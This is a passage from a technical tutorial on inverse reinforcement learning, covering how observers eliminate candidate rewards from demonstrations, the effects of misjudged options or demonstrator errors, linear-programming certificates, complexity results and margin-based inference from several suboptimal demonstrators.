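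If the observer overlooks an alternative, the true reward is still not eliminated. Each alternative restricts the reward to one half-space, and the true reward lies in all of these half-spaces because the demonstrator chose the best option. Leaving one out can only enlarge the set of remaining candidates.

Now suppose the observer wrongly believes that the agent can cut corners diagonally. At place 1, one diagonal step would give a dry route of four steps. The agent took five dry steps, which is worse than four for every value of w, so the observer eliminates every candidate and the failure is obvious. If the observer makes the mistake only at place 2, two diagonal steps would give a dry route of five steps, and crossing the mud would be optimal only if w were at most 2. Together with the evidence from place 1, this leaves w = 2 as the only candidate, and the observer has no sign that it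 is wrong.

| Observer's mistake | Survivors after both places | Is the true value, 3, kept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4 | yes |
| Overlooks the seven-step dry route at place 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes |
| Imagines a six-step dry route at place 2 | 2, 3 | yes |
| Imagines a five-step dry route at place 2 | 2 | no |
| Imagines a four-step dry route at place 1 | none | no |

The six-step route in the third row is also imaginary, yet it improves the inference by eliminating w = 4. It does not eliminate the true value, under which it costs 6, the same as crossing the mud. An imagined option eliminates the true value only if it would have been better than the observed choice under the true reward.

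Freedman and colleagues studied the same mistakes with a robot that treats people as noisily rational. They simulated people choosing routes through four 20 by 20 grids containing lava, and gave the robot a wrong set of options. When the robot's set and the person's set both contained the truly best option, the average harm was close to zero. When only the robot's set contained it, the robot did worse. The average loss from acting on its mistaken belief was 0.23 when its set included everything the person could do and more, and 2.06 when the two sets only partly overlapped. The largest single loss was 24.7.

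The worst losses came when the person had only bad routes to choose from and the robot assumed that much better ones were available. In one case the simulated person disliked both lava and long walks, and picked the better of two bad routes. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava. An exact observer would do no better, because the imagined routes would eliminate the true reward and leave opposite ones.

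The noisy model and the exact rule differ when the best option is in both sets. Under the noisy model, robots that overlooked options tended to become overconfident, and robots that assumed extra options tended to become underconfident. Under the exact rule, an observer that overlooks options eliminates fewer candidates and so is less certain. A noisy observer divides by a sum over all the options, so an extra option lowers the likelihood of the observed choice under every candidate. The size of the drop varies between candidates, so the resulting belief can be flatter or sharper.

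For noisy observers, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of options. That looks risky for an exact observer, which can permanently eliminate the true reward if it includes a single option the demonstrator didn't have. A short list of options that the demonstrator definitely had is safer, although the observer will then keep too many candidates.

### Checking a complete policy

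The check is much easier if the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy in a small Markov decision process. By the theorem of Ng and Russell, the observer then only has to consider one-step deviations, in which the demonstrator takes a different action once and then returns to its policy. If no such deviation does better in any state, no other policy does either, even one that leads to a loss now and a gain only after several more unusual actions.

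If no one-step deviation from a policy π improves the return in any state, a longer deviation cannot improve it either. The proof uses the argument behind policy improvement, a standard planning method. Suppose an agent follows a rival policy for n steps and then returns to π. The last of those n steps is a one-step deviation from π, so replacing it with π's own action does not lower the return. The agent now follows the rival for only n − 1 steps. Repeating the replacement removes all the rival's steps without lowering the return, so following the rival for n steps is no better than following π throughout. With a discount factor below 1, everything after step n matters less and less as n grows, so following the rival forever is no better either.

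The argument works only if the condition holds in every state, including states that π never reaches, because the rival may pass through any of them and each replacement happens at the state the rival has reached.

When rewards depend only on the state, the conditions become simpler. In Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward of the current state drops out of the derivation because the agent collects it whatever it does. The conditions then compare actions only by the expected value, under π, of the next state. Since those values are linear in the reward, the observer can put the conditions into a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The Gradient points out that this makes the search for a reward efficient.

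*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works through a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent stops in the top left cell, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. The observer does not know the reward of a white cell, w₀, or of a grey one, w₁. From the top right, the agent goes down and around the grey cell. The alternative is to go straight through it, and with γ = 0.9 the comparison is

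$$w_0(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4) \ge w_0 + \gamma w_1 + \gamma^2 w_0$$

which simplifies to 2.539 w₀ ≥ w₁. The other conditions add only that w₀ cannot be positive, since otherwise the agent would keep walking to collect more reward. A grey cell must therefore be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. There are 1,024 ways to assign one of four actions to each of the five cells where the agent moves, but the observer needs at most 15 comparisons, and only two of them matter.

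### A certificate for the best route

Linear programming offers another way to make the check, in which the observer gives each state a number that limits the return obtainable from it. The numbers are valid if, for every state s and action a,

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. Kim and colleagues write all these conditions together as Mᵀv ≥ r, where the matrix M contains the transitions and the discount factor. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, the normalised discounted frequency of each state and action. Every such d satisfies Md = (1 − γ)μ₀, where μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. Since frequencies are never negative, it follows that

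$$r^\top d \le (M^\top v)^\top d = v^\top M d = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0^\top v$$

The left side is the policy's return, up to the factor 1 − γ, and the right side does not depend on the policy. Any valid v therefore gives a single upper bound on the return of every policy. If the demonstrator's return equals this bound, v is a certificate that no policy can do better. Linear programming duality guarantees that every optimal demonstrator has such a certificate.

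The same idea works for the undiscounted walk in the mud. Suppose place 1 has two rows of four cells, with the start at the bottom left, the goal at the bottom right, and the mud next to the start. For w = 3, the following numbers are valid.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −5 (start) | −2 (mud) | −1 | 0 (goal) |

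For each of the 18 possible moves, the number in the cell the agent leaves is at least the reward for the move plus the number in the cell it enters. For example, stepping from the start into the mud has a reward of −4 and leads to a cell numbered −2, for a total of −6, which is below the start's −5. Adding up these inequalities along any route from the start to the goal shows that no route has a return above −5. The dry detour has a return of exactly −5, so the candidate w = 3 survives. With w = 1, stepping into the mud has a reward of −2, which raises the total to −4. The detour's return is still −5, so it is no longer optimal and w = 1 is eliminated.

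Anyone who has the certificate can check it without planning, though producing it amounts to solving the planning problem. Kim and colleagues' formulation also avoids planning separately for each candidate. Both r and v appear linearly in the conditions, so a single linear programme can search for a reward and its certificate together:

$$\text{find } r \text{ and } v \text{ such that } M^\top v \ge r \text{ and } (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0^\top v = r^\top d_e$$

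Here d_e is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The observer still has to know every transition, because v must assign a valid number to every state, including those the demonstrator never visited.

### Why one trajectory is harder

Observers seldom have a complete policy. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls a finite set of trajectories the more realistic case. It would be convenient to keep the one-step comparisons and apply them only to the states on the trajectory, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the survivors of a set of demonstrations in this way:

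$$w^\top\big(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every demonstrated } (s,a) \text{ and every action } b$$

The vector μ^(s, b) contains the expected feature totals if the agent takes action b in state s and then follows the demonstrator's policy π.

If the world is deterministic and the observer sees a complete trajectory, these inequalities are necessary for the trajectory to be optimal. Deviating once and then following π is an available alternative, so any candidate reward function that makes it better than the observed trajectory should be eliminated. But the inequalities are not sufficient, because a candidate that satisfies them may still give a higher return for deviating and then continuing differently from π.

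Suppose an agent can take action a, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or action b, which gives no reward and leads to a choice between c and d. Under the true reward function, c gives 0 and d gives −1. The agent takes a, and would have taken c after b. Now consider a candidate reward function that differs only in giving d a reward of 5. The one-step test compares a, which gives 1, with b followed by c, which gives 0, so the candidate passes. But under this candidate b followed by d gives 5, so a is not optimal and the exact rule eliminates the candidate.

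The test in effect leaves out a route. An omission of this kind keeps too many candidates but never eliminates the true one. With the complete policy, the observer would have caught the error, because Ng and Russell's conditions also apply at the second choice, where the agent would take c but d is better under the candidate reward. The trajectory never reaches that choice, so the restricted test has no inequality for it.

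If the observer sees only part of a trajectory, the test can also eliminate a candidate it should keep. Suppose the observer sees the agent choose a over b, but does not see a later choice that follows a. The test evaluates a as if the agent then continued as the demonstrator would. A candidate might make a the best action because of some other continuation, but fail the test because it gives the demonstrator's continuation a low return. Amin and Singh's definition for partly observed policies would keep this candidate.

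The test is also hard for an observer to use. The continuation after b passes through states that the observer may never have seen the demonstrator visit, so computing it requires a policy the observer does not have. A teacher who knows the policy does not have this problem, which is why the inequalities suit the teaching algorithm in that paper. An observer without the policy needs the version in the paper's appendix, which requires that Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, b), where Q\* is the return from taking the action and then acting optimally *under the candidate*. This version rules out the reward of 5 for d, but computing Q\* is the same planning problem as before.

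### How hard the check can be

A problem is tractable, or in the class P, if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its description. Linear programming is in P. Planning in a Markov decision process is a linear programme with one variable per state and one constraint per state and action, so it is tractable if the description lists all the states. A theorem of Ahuja and Orlin, which Bulut and Ralphs apply, implies that the inverse problem is then tractable too, at least if the observer looks for the reward nearest to an initial guess and measures distance by the total size of the changes or the size of the largest one.

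A short description often implies a huge number of states. A delivery robot with 30 stops must track which ones it has made, and there are more than a billion combinations. Many planning problems of this kind are *integer programmes*, which involve finding the best values of a set of variables subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

Two further classes describe how easily someone can prove an answer. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. "Is there a delivery round shorter than 50 kilometres?" is in NP because one such round proves the answer is yes. "Are all rounds at least 50 kilometres long?" is in coNP because a single shorter round proves the answer is no. The *complete* problems in each class are its hardest.

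Bulut and Ralphs place integer programmes and their inverses in these classes. The ordinary problem is to find a solution with the highest value under a known objective. The inverse problem is to find, among the objectives that make a given solution optimal, the one closest to an estimate.

| Question | Ordinary problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an answer at least this good? | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
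| Is no answer better than this? | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this exactly the best value? | DP-complete | DP-complete |

For the inverse problem, a better answer is an objective closer to the estimate. DP is the class of questions that combine one question from NP with one from coNP. Whether a given value is exactly the best is such a question, since some answer must reach it and none may exceed it. By this measure, inferring the objective is as hard as optimising it. Bulut and Ralphs also show that, with either distance measure above, an observer can solve the inverse problem by solving polynomially many ordinary ones.

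The first row of the table implies that the observer may have no short proof that an objective near their estimate explains the choice. Producing the objective is not enough, because someone must also check that no alternative is better under it, and this check is itself a coNP question. If a short proof existed whenever such an objective did, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. There is always a short proof when no such objective exists, because with n unknown weights, at most n + 1 feasible alternatives are enough to show that no objective within the given distance makes the choice optimal.

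One step in the hardness proof does not carry over directly to an observed demonstrator. To show that the first inverse question is coNP-complete, Bulut and Ralphs construct a target that may not be feasible, whereas an observed trajectory is always feasible. To adapt the proof, suppose the demonstrator can choose either a solution of a hard integer programme with a bounded set of solutions or an extra option with a fixed payoff of α under the candidate, and that it chooses the extra option. The observer can keep the candidate only if no solution of the integer programme is worth more than α. Deciding this is coNP-complete, even though the observed choice is feasible and the observer is testing only one candidate.

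### When only similar alternatives count

Continuous motion also increases the computation the check requires. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, the car's state consists of five numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle. A grid with a hundred values for each has ten billion cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so methods that plan on a grid soon become impractical.

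Planners for continuous motion usually start with a trajectory and adjust it until no small change improves it. The result is a local optimum, and a very different trajectory may still be better. An observer who tests candidate rewards with such a planner will miss some better trajectories and so keep rewards that should be eliminated. The exact rule has a more serious problem if the demonstrator also plans this way, because the observed trajectory may not be globally optimal even under the true reward. An observer who finds a better trajectory will then eliminate the true reward.

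Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, therefore assume only that the demonstrator's trajectory is close to a local optimum. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. Their starting point is a noisily rational demonstrator, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the return. To get actual probabilities, one has to divide by a total over all possible sequences of actions, which again requires planning over the whole space. Levine and Koltun replace the return with a quadratic approximation around the observed actions, which gives the log-likelihood

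$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|{-H}| - \tfrac{d_u}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The vector g contains the slope of the return with respect to each action, the matrix H contains its curvature, and d_u is the number of action variables. At a local peak, g is zero and the return curves downwards in every direction. The first term is zero at the peak and negative away from it. If the return is quadratic, this term is minus the amount by which the observed trajectory's return falls short of the nearby peak. The second term is larger for rewards under which the peak is sharper. The formula does not compare the observed trajectory with distant alternatives.

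They tested the method on a simulated agent moving around a plane with one region of high reward and four pits. Some demonstrations were globally optimal, and others came from improving a random sequence of actions until it reached a local optimum. They scored each inferred reward by planning globally with it from 32 new starting points. Their method converged to the correct policy with both kinds of demonstration. Maximum entropy IRL, which uses the same noisy model but considers the whole space, did not converge to the correct policy when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many it received. Some of its error came from having to divide the plane into a grid. On a simulated robot arm, it became impractical with more than two joints, while the local method still worked.

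There is also a proof that a local condition makes the inverse problem easier for non-convex quadratic programmes, which can have many local optima and are NP-complete. Siming Huang (2021) shows in *The Inverse Problems of some Mathematical Programming Problems* that a polynomial-time algorithm solves the inverse problem if the observed point only has to satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are first-order requirements that local optima normally meet.

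Checking only local optimality is easier, but it gives the observer less information. If the car in the merging example merges ahead, the exact rule eliminates the most cautious candidate. A local check may keep that candidate, because no small adjustment turns merging ahead into merging behind. The observer can still learn something from small adjustments, since a cautious car that had committed to merging ahead would have left more room.

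Levine and Koltun's driving experiment suggests that an observer can learn a good deal from such details. From 13-second examples of people driving in a simulator, their method learned separate rewards for an aggressive driver, an evasive one and a tailgater. The aggressive reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the person, and the evasive reward produced 150.1, compared with 149.5. The tailgater reward was less accurate, producing 97.5, compared with 115.3. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when demonstrations are globally optimal, their method ignores this, and methods that use it can learn more from each demonstration.

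## Rules that allow for error

The exact rule can fail because the observer misjudges a trajectory or because the demonstrator acts imperfectly. The same formula describes both kinds of error, so it is easy to lose track of whose mistakes are being modelled.

### An observer who misjudges optimality

Huang and colleagues keep the assumption that the robot behaves optimally and weaken the assumption about the person. For each candidate θ, their observer compares the observed trajectory ξ with ξ_θ, the best trajectory under θ. The observer then uses the distance d between the two in one of these ways:

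$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(\xi_\theta, \xi) > \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_\theta, \xi)}$$

The threshold observer, on the left, eliminates a candidate only if the distance exceeds the tolerance τ. The graded observer, on the right, never eliminates a candidate but treats it as less probable as the distance grows, at a rate set by λ.

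One way to measure the distance is by return, using the optimality gap:

$$d(\xi_\theta, \xi) = \theta^\top \phi(\xi_\theta) - \theta^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no available trajectory scores higher than the observed one. A threshold observer with τ = 0 therefore keeps the same candidates as the exact rule, so exact inference is a special case of this model.

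In the mud example, the agent took the dry route at place 1 and crossed the mud at place 2. If w were 1, crossing the mud at place 1 would have saved one unit, so the candidate w = 1 has a gap of 1 there. The last three columns give the posterior after both choices.

| w | Gap at place 1 | Gap at place 2 | Exact rule | Threshold, τ = 1 | Graded, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
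| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The threshold observer keeps 1 to 5, so the true value gets a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/3. The graded observer gives 2, 3 and 4 a weight of 1 each, 1 and 5 about 0.37 each, and 0 and 6 about 0.14 each. The weights add up to about 4.01, so the true value gets roughly 0.25. The demonstrator made no mistakes here, so allowing for error only made these observers less certain of the true value.

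Seeing the same walk again changes nothing for the threshold observer, just as under the exact rule. The graded observer multiplies by the same factor each time, so five viewings of the walk at place 1 would cut the weight of w = 1 to e⁻⁵, or less than 1%. Counting every viewing makes sense if the demonstrator decides afresh each time and might have erred, but it makes less sense for a robot that always repeats the same optimal walk, unless each viewing gives the person another chance to judge it.

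An observer might misjudge things other than return. Huang and colleagues also measure distance by physical position, averaging over time how far apart the car would be on the two trajectories. This models a person who confuses trajectories that look alike, whatever their returns. At place 1, the values 0 and 1 both predict the muddy route, so they have the same physical distance, although the gap for 0 is twice as large.

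The third measure compares the type of manoeuvre. The distance is zero if both trajectories merge ahead or both merge behind, and infinite otherwise. An infinite distance gives a weight of zero under the exponential as well as under the threshold, so the graded and threshold versions are the same, which leaves five distinct models rather than six. In the driving example this observer is very lenient, because it treats merging behind with a one-metre gap the same as merging behind with a ten-metre gap.

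Measuring error by return makes the result depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every weight in a candidate doubles every gap, so an observer who uses a threshold and considers weights of every size will keep any reward whose weights are small enough. The exact rule avoids this problem because a gap of zero stays zero at any scale. The mud example avoids it because the penalty for a step is fixed at 1. Measuring error by physical distance also avoids it, because rescaling a reward does not change its best trajectory.

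To choose τ and λ, Huang and colleagues reasoned that people can learn from examples, so τ cannot be very large, and that they need more than one or two, so τ cannot be very small. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and took the value that led their teaching algorithm to choose the most distinct examples, provided the examples raised the probability of the true reward by at least 0.1. The values therefore reflect an expectation about human learners rather than measurements of them.

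### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Now suppose the observer makes no errors but the agent does. At place 1 the agent mistakenly crosses the mud, incurring a penalty of 6 when the dry route's penalty would have been 5. At place 2 it correctly crosses the mud, as before.

The exact observer concludes from place 1 that w is at most 2. Place 2 shows only that w is at most 4, so the remaining candidates are 0, 1 and 2. The observer has permanently eliminated the true value and has no sign of the error, because each remaining candidate explains everything it saw. If the agent had also wrongly taken the dry route at place 2, no candidate would have remained, and the observer would have noticed that something was wrong.

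Further correct behaviour makes the inference worse, because it leaves the observer certain of a wrong value of w. If the agent passes place 1 again and takes the dry route, w must also be at least 2. The only remaining candidate is then w = 2, under which the two routes tie and either choice is optimal.

Tolerating some error helps. With τ = 1, the threshold observer who sees the original mistake keeps the values 0 to 3 and gives the true one a probability of 1/4. The graded observer with λ = 1 gives it about 0.10. Neither observer favours the true value, but both can recover with more evidence, or at least avoid ruling it out.

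### The noisily rational demonstrator

The usual way to allow for a demonstrator's mistakes is to assume that they are random and that costly ones are rare. A noisily rational demonstrator takes each trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its return:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\lambda \theta^\top \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\lambda \theta^\top \phi(\xi')}}$$

A large λ describes a careful demonstrator, and λ = 0 describes one that picks at random. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses this model. It selects the highest-entropy probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals, because that distribution adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals.

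Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL applies the same idea to single actions, with P(a | s) proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). Another variant, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that the demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these two models and perfect optimality the "standard" behavioural models, since most IRL algorithms assume one of them.

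The trajectory formula is closely related to the graded observer's. Multiply its top and bottom by exp(−λθ·φ(ξ_θ)), a number that depends on the candidate but not on which trajectory the demonstrator took. The probability does not change, and each return turns into minus an optimality gap:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_\theta, \xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_\theta, \xi')}}$$

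When distance is measured by return, the numerator equals the graded observer's weight. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a perfect observer of an erring demonstrator as equivalent to an erring observer of a perfect one, since both update in the same way. We cannot tell from a person's updated beliefs whether they assumed the demonstrator was perfect, but we might be able to tell from their predictions. Someone who thinks the car is perfect should expect its best trajectory every time, while someone who thinks it is noisy should expect some variety.

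The equivalence requires the denominator, which Huang and colleagues left out of their experiments after finding that it made very little difference. It does matter in the mud example. With two routes at place 1, three at place 2 and λ = 1, the full formula again gives the true value about 0.25 after the correct walks, but it lowers w = 2 to 0.21 and w = 4 to 0.20. This is because, under each of those values, another route was somewhere as good as the one taken, and an agent choosing at random between ties would often have taken it instead.

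The denominator matters more when the agent errs. Suppose the agent crosses the mud at place 1 once by mistake, takes the dry route there on the next three visits, and crosses the mud at place 2. The exact observer rules out every value except w = 2. The noisily rational observer assigns probability 0.38 to the true value, w = 3, 0.28 to w = 2 and 0.20 to w = 4. Without the denominator, w = 2 would remain about 2.7 times as probable as w = 3 no matter how many correct walks followed, because a dry walk has a gap of zero under both values.

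### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random errors average out over enough demonstrations, but many human errors do not. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who has the true map and assumes that Alice planned with it infers that she prefers fast food.

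They simulated this in three mazes with passages that the demonstrator failed to notice. In two of the mazes, the demonstrator's preferred goal could be reached only through those passages, so it went to the other goal. A standard IRL observer wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the other goal was worth more. An observer that inferred the demonstrator's beliefs about the passages along with its reward got the preference right. Modelling Alice as noisy does not help, because her choice looks deliberate on every visit.

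A demonstrator who is still learning causes a similar problem. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated learners on a slippery 5 by 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories, an observer that treated the learner as noisily rational with a fixed policy had barely raised the probability of the true reward above 4%. Early trajectories misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

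An observer that modelled the learning did much better, even with some of the details wrong. For one type of learner, it assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of incorrect settings for how the learner learned. In some environments, a learner even revealed more about its reward than a demonstrator with a fixed policy. Suppose every action leads to an apple or a banana with equal probability. You can't tell from the choices of a fixed-policy demonstrator which fruit it prefers, but a learner that gets an apple and repeats the action, wrongly believing that it helped, shows that it likes apples.

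### Eliminating with a margin for each demonstrator

Elimination can also tolerate an imperfect demonstrator if the observer knows roughly how large the errors are, even without a theory of how they arise. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how well a reward fits a policy by the optimality gap, which is how far the policy falls short of the optimum under that reward. If the observer knows that the demonstrator's gap is between L and U, the feasible set contains the rewards that produce a gap in that range. Setting both limits to zero gives the exact rule.

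A lower limit above zero on the agent's loss can eliminate candidates. In the walk with one mistake, suppose the observer knows that the agent lost between 1 and 2 units at place 1 and none at place 2. Only 3 and 4 survive, because under the smaller values the agent's choice at place 1 would not have been a mistake.

Lazzati and colleagues have another reason to prefer a graded measure. They prove that observers cannot learn the feasible set efficiently from samples when there are many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In that linear setting, the number of samples their algorithm needs to estimate the transitions grows with the number of features rather than with the number of states.

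Kim and colleagues apply the idea to a group of demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε_k on its suboptimality. The observer keeps a reward r only if it respects all the limits at once:

$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Here d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends on each state and action, and the maximum is over all policies. The inequality has the same form as the return-based threshold, but ε describes how well a demonstrator performs rather than how finely an observer can judge, as τ does. Because the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, each gap lies between 0 and 1, and a reward cannot pass the test merely by being small. The linear-programming certificate still applies, with ε_k as the permitted distance between the demonstrator's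 return and the upper bound.

As under the exact rule, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. The set is guaranteed to shrink if ε is less than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends a tenth of its time on others, ε must be below 0.002 to meet this condition. The limit is so small partly because a total reward of 1 is spread over every state and action.

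### How close the surviving rewards come

Kim and colleagues measure success by how suboptimal the truly optimal policy, with occupancy d\*, can be at worst under the surviving rewards. If this mismatch is zero, the policy is optimal under every surviving reward. They prove two upper bounds on the mismatch, both assuming that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward.

The simpler result applies when some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If the average has occupancy d and an average limit of ε, the mismatch is at most

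$$\lVert d - d^\star \rVert_1 + \varepsilon$$

where the first term adds up the differences in time spent on each state and action. Under any surviving reward, the averaged behaviour is at most ε below the optimum, because its return is the average of the demonstrators' returns. Replacing it with d\* changes the return by at most the total difference in occupancy, because no reward exceeds 1. A single demonstrator that spends 5% of its time on the wrong actions instead of the right ones differs from d\* by 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the mismatch is at most 0.15.

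The other result does not need anyone close to optimal. Suppose r̃ is a wrong reward, under which d\* is more than δ below the optimum. To eliminate it, the observer needs a demonstrator k and some reference reward r′ that makes d\* optimal, with two properties. Under r′, the demonstrator's gap must be within δ of its declared limit. And changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must not reduce the advantage of d\* over the demonstrator. Writing Gap(r, d) for how far d falls short of the optimum under r, it follows that

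$$\text{Gap}(\tilde r, d_k) = \text{Gap}(\tilde r, d^\star) + (\tilde r - r')^\top (d^\star - d_k) + \text{Gap}(r', d_k)$$

The first term on the right is more than δ, the second is at least zero, and the third is at least ε_k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k rules out r̃. If every such wrong reward has a demonstrator like this, the mismatch is at most δ. Finitely many demonstrators are enough if the condition also covers wrong rewards with a gap of exactly δ.

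This result means that a group of specialists can reveal a goal that none of them achieves. It also shows why ε must be neither too strict nor too generous. A limit that is too strict can eliminate the true reward, as the exact rule did after the agent's mistake. If the limit is too generous, no demonstrator comes near its limit and the argument no longer applies.

### Where fitting all the data goes wrong

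A likelihood method finds the reward that best explains all the demonstrations together, so many bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues construct a case with one state and two actions, the first better than the second. One demonstrator almost always takes the better action, so its declared limit, ε, is small. Several others always take the worse action and have an ε of 1.

Bad demonstrators with a limit of 1 exclude no candidates, so they don't affect the result of the elimination method. If the good demonstrator errs 5% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, no surviving reward function can favour the worse action by more than about 0.053. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the log-likelihoods of all the demonstrators' choices. If it assumes the same noise level (β = 1) for all of them, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the inferred reward function favour the worse action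 by more than 0.5.

An observer who knew the declared limits would presumably assume more noise in the bad demonstrators. It would then take more bad demonstrators to cause the failure, but it could still happen. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, about 200 bad demonstrators would have the same effect. For any fixed, positive values of β, some number of bad demonstrators produces a constant error, even as the elimination method's error bound approaches zero.

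Methods that learn from rankings can also fail. In a second constructed case with three actions, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The observer learns only that each of the first three demonstrators outperforms the fourth. The ranking method assigns all the reward to the second action, because this fits two of the comparisons well and the other tolerably. The optimal policy therefore scores as low as possible under the inferred reward.

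This example is less damaging than it sounds because it leaves out the most useful comparisons. If the observer also learned that the best demonstrator outperforms each of the two middling ones, and those two took the best action rarely enough, the same ranking formula would assign the whole reward to the best action. Such comparisons are not always available, and demonstrators with different specialities may have no clear order. When reliable comparisons exist, Kim and colleagues can add them to the elimination method as further linear constraints.

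### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent from one cell to another. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the next knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, which no other demonstrator knew, and behaved as though the rest did not exist. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The numbers below show how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

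| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Elimination with margins | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Elimination with margins | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half of the table is the better test of the theory. Elimination recovered most of what mattered from twenty specialists, none of them close to optimal, while maximum entropy hardly improved. The experiment used ε = 0.1 and β = 1 for every demonstrator, so it does not show how maximum entropy would do with a better-chosen noise level.

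In the other test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A correct solution calls up to five tools in sequence: add, subtract, multiply, divide and power. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They then measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool.

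With the elimination method, the correct solution won 63.7% of the time after one demonstrator and 75.2% after all five, averaging 70.2%. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% reported for a constant reward. It had learned to reward the placeholder, which was the most common item in its data.

The comparison somewhat favoured the elimination method. The method uses a poor baseline solution to help choose among the surviving rewards, and in this test the baseline had "unknown" in place of every tool. The demonstrators made the same mistake, so the baseline gave the method a direct hint about what to penalise. Some of the method's advantage may come from this hint rather than from the margins.

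In both experiments the researchers could build demonstrators of known ability. When ε is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and gradually lowering it, while tracking the result's performance on validation data and how badly it violates the constraints. This is sensible, but it requires an independent way to tell good performance from bad.

### Why behaviour cannot supply the margin

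Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it is impossible to infer both a demonstrator's reward and the size of its errors from its behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward.

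The agent in the mud might dislike mud and long walks and choose the best route, or it might love both and always choose the worst route. It would take the same steps in every grid either way, so the extra environments that resolve Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity cannot distinguish the two cases. A machine acting on the person's behalf also has no safe policy, because for any policy it adopts, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

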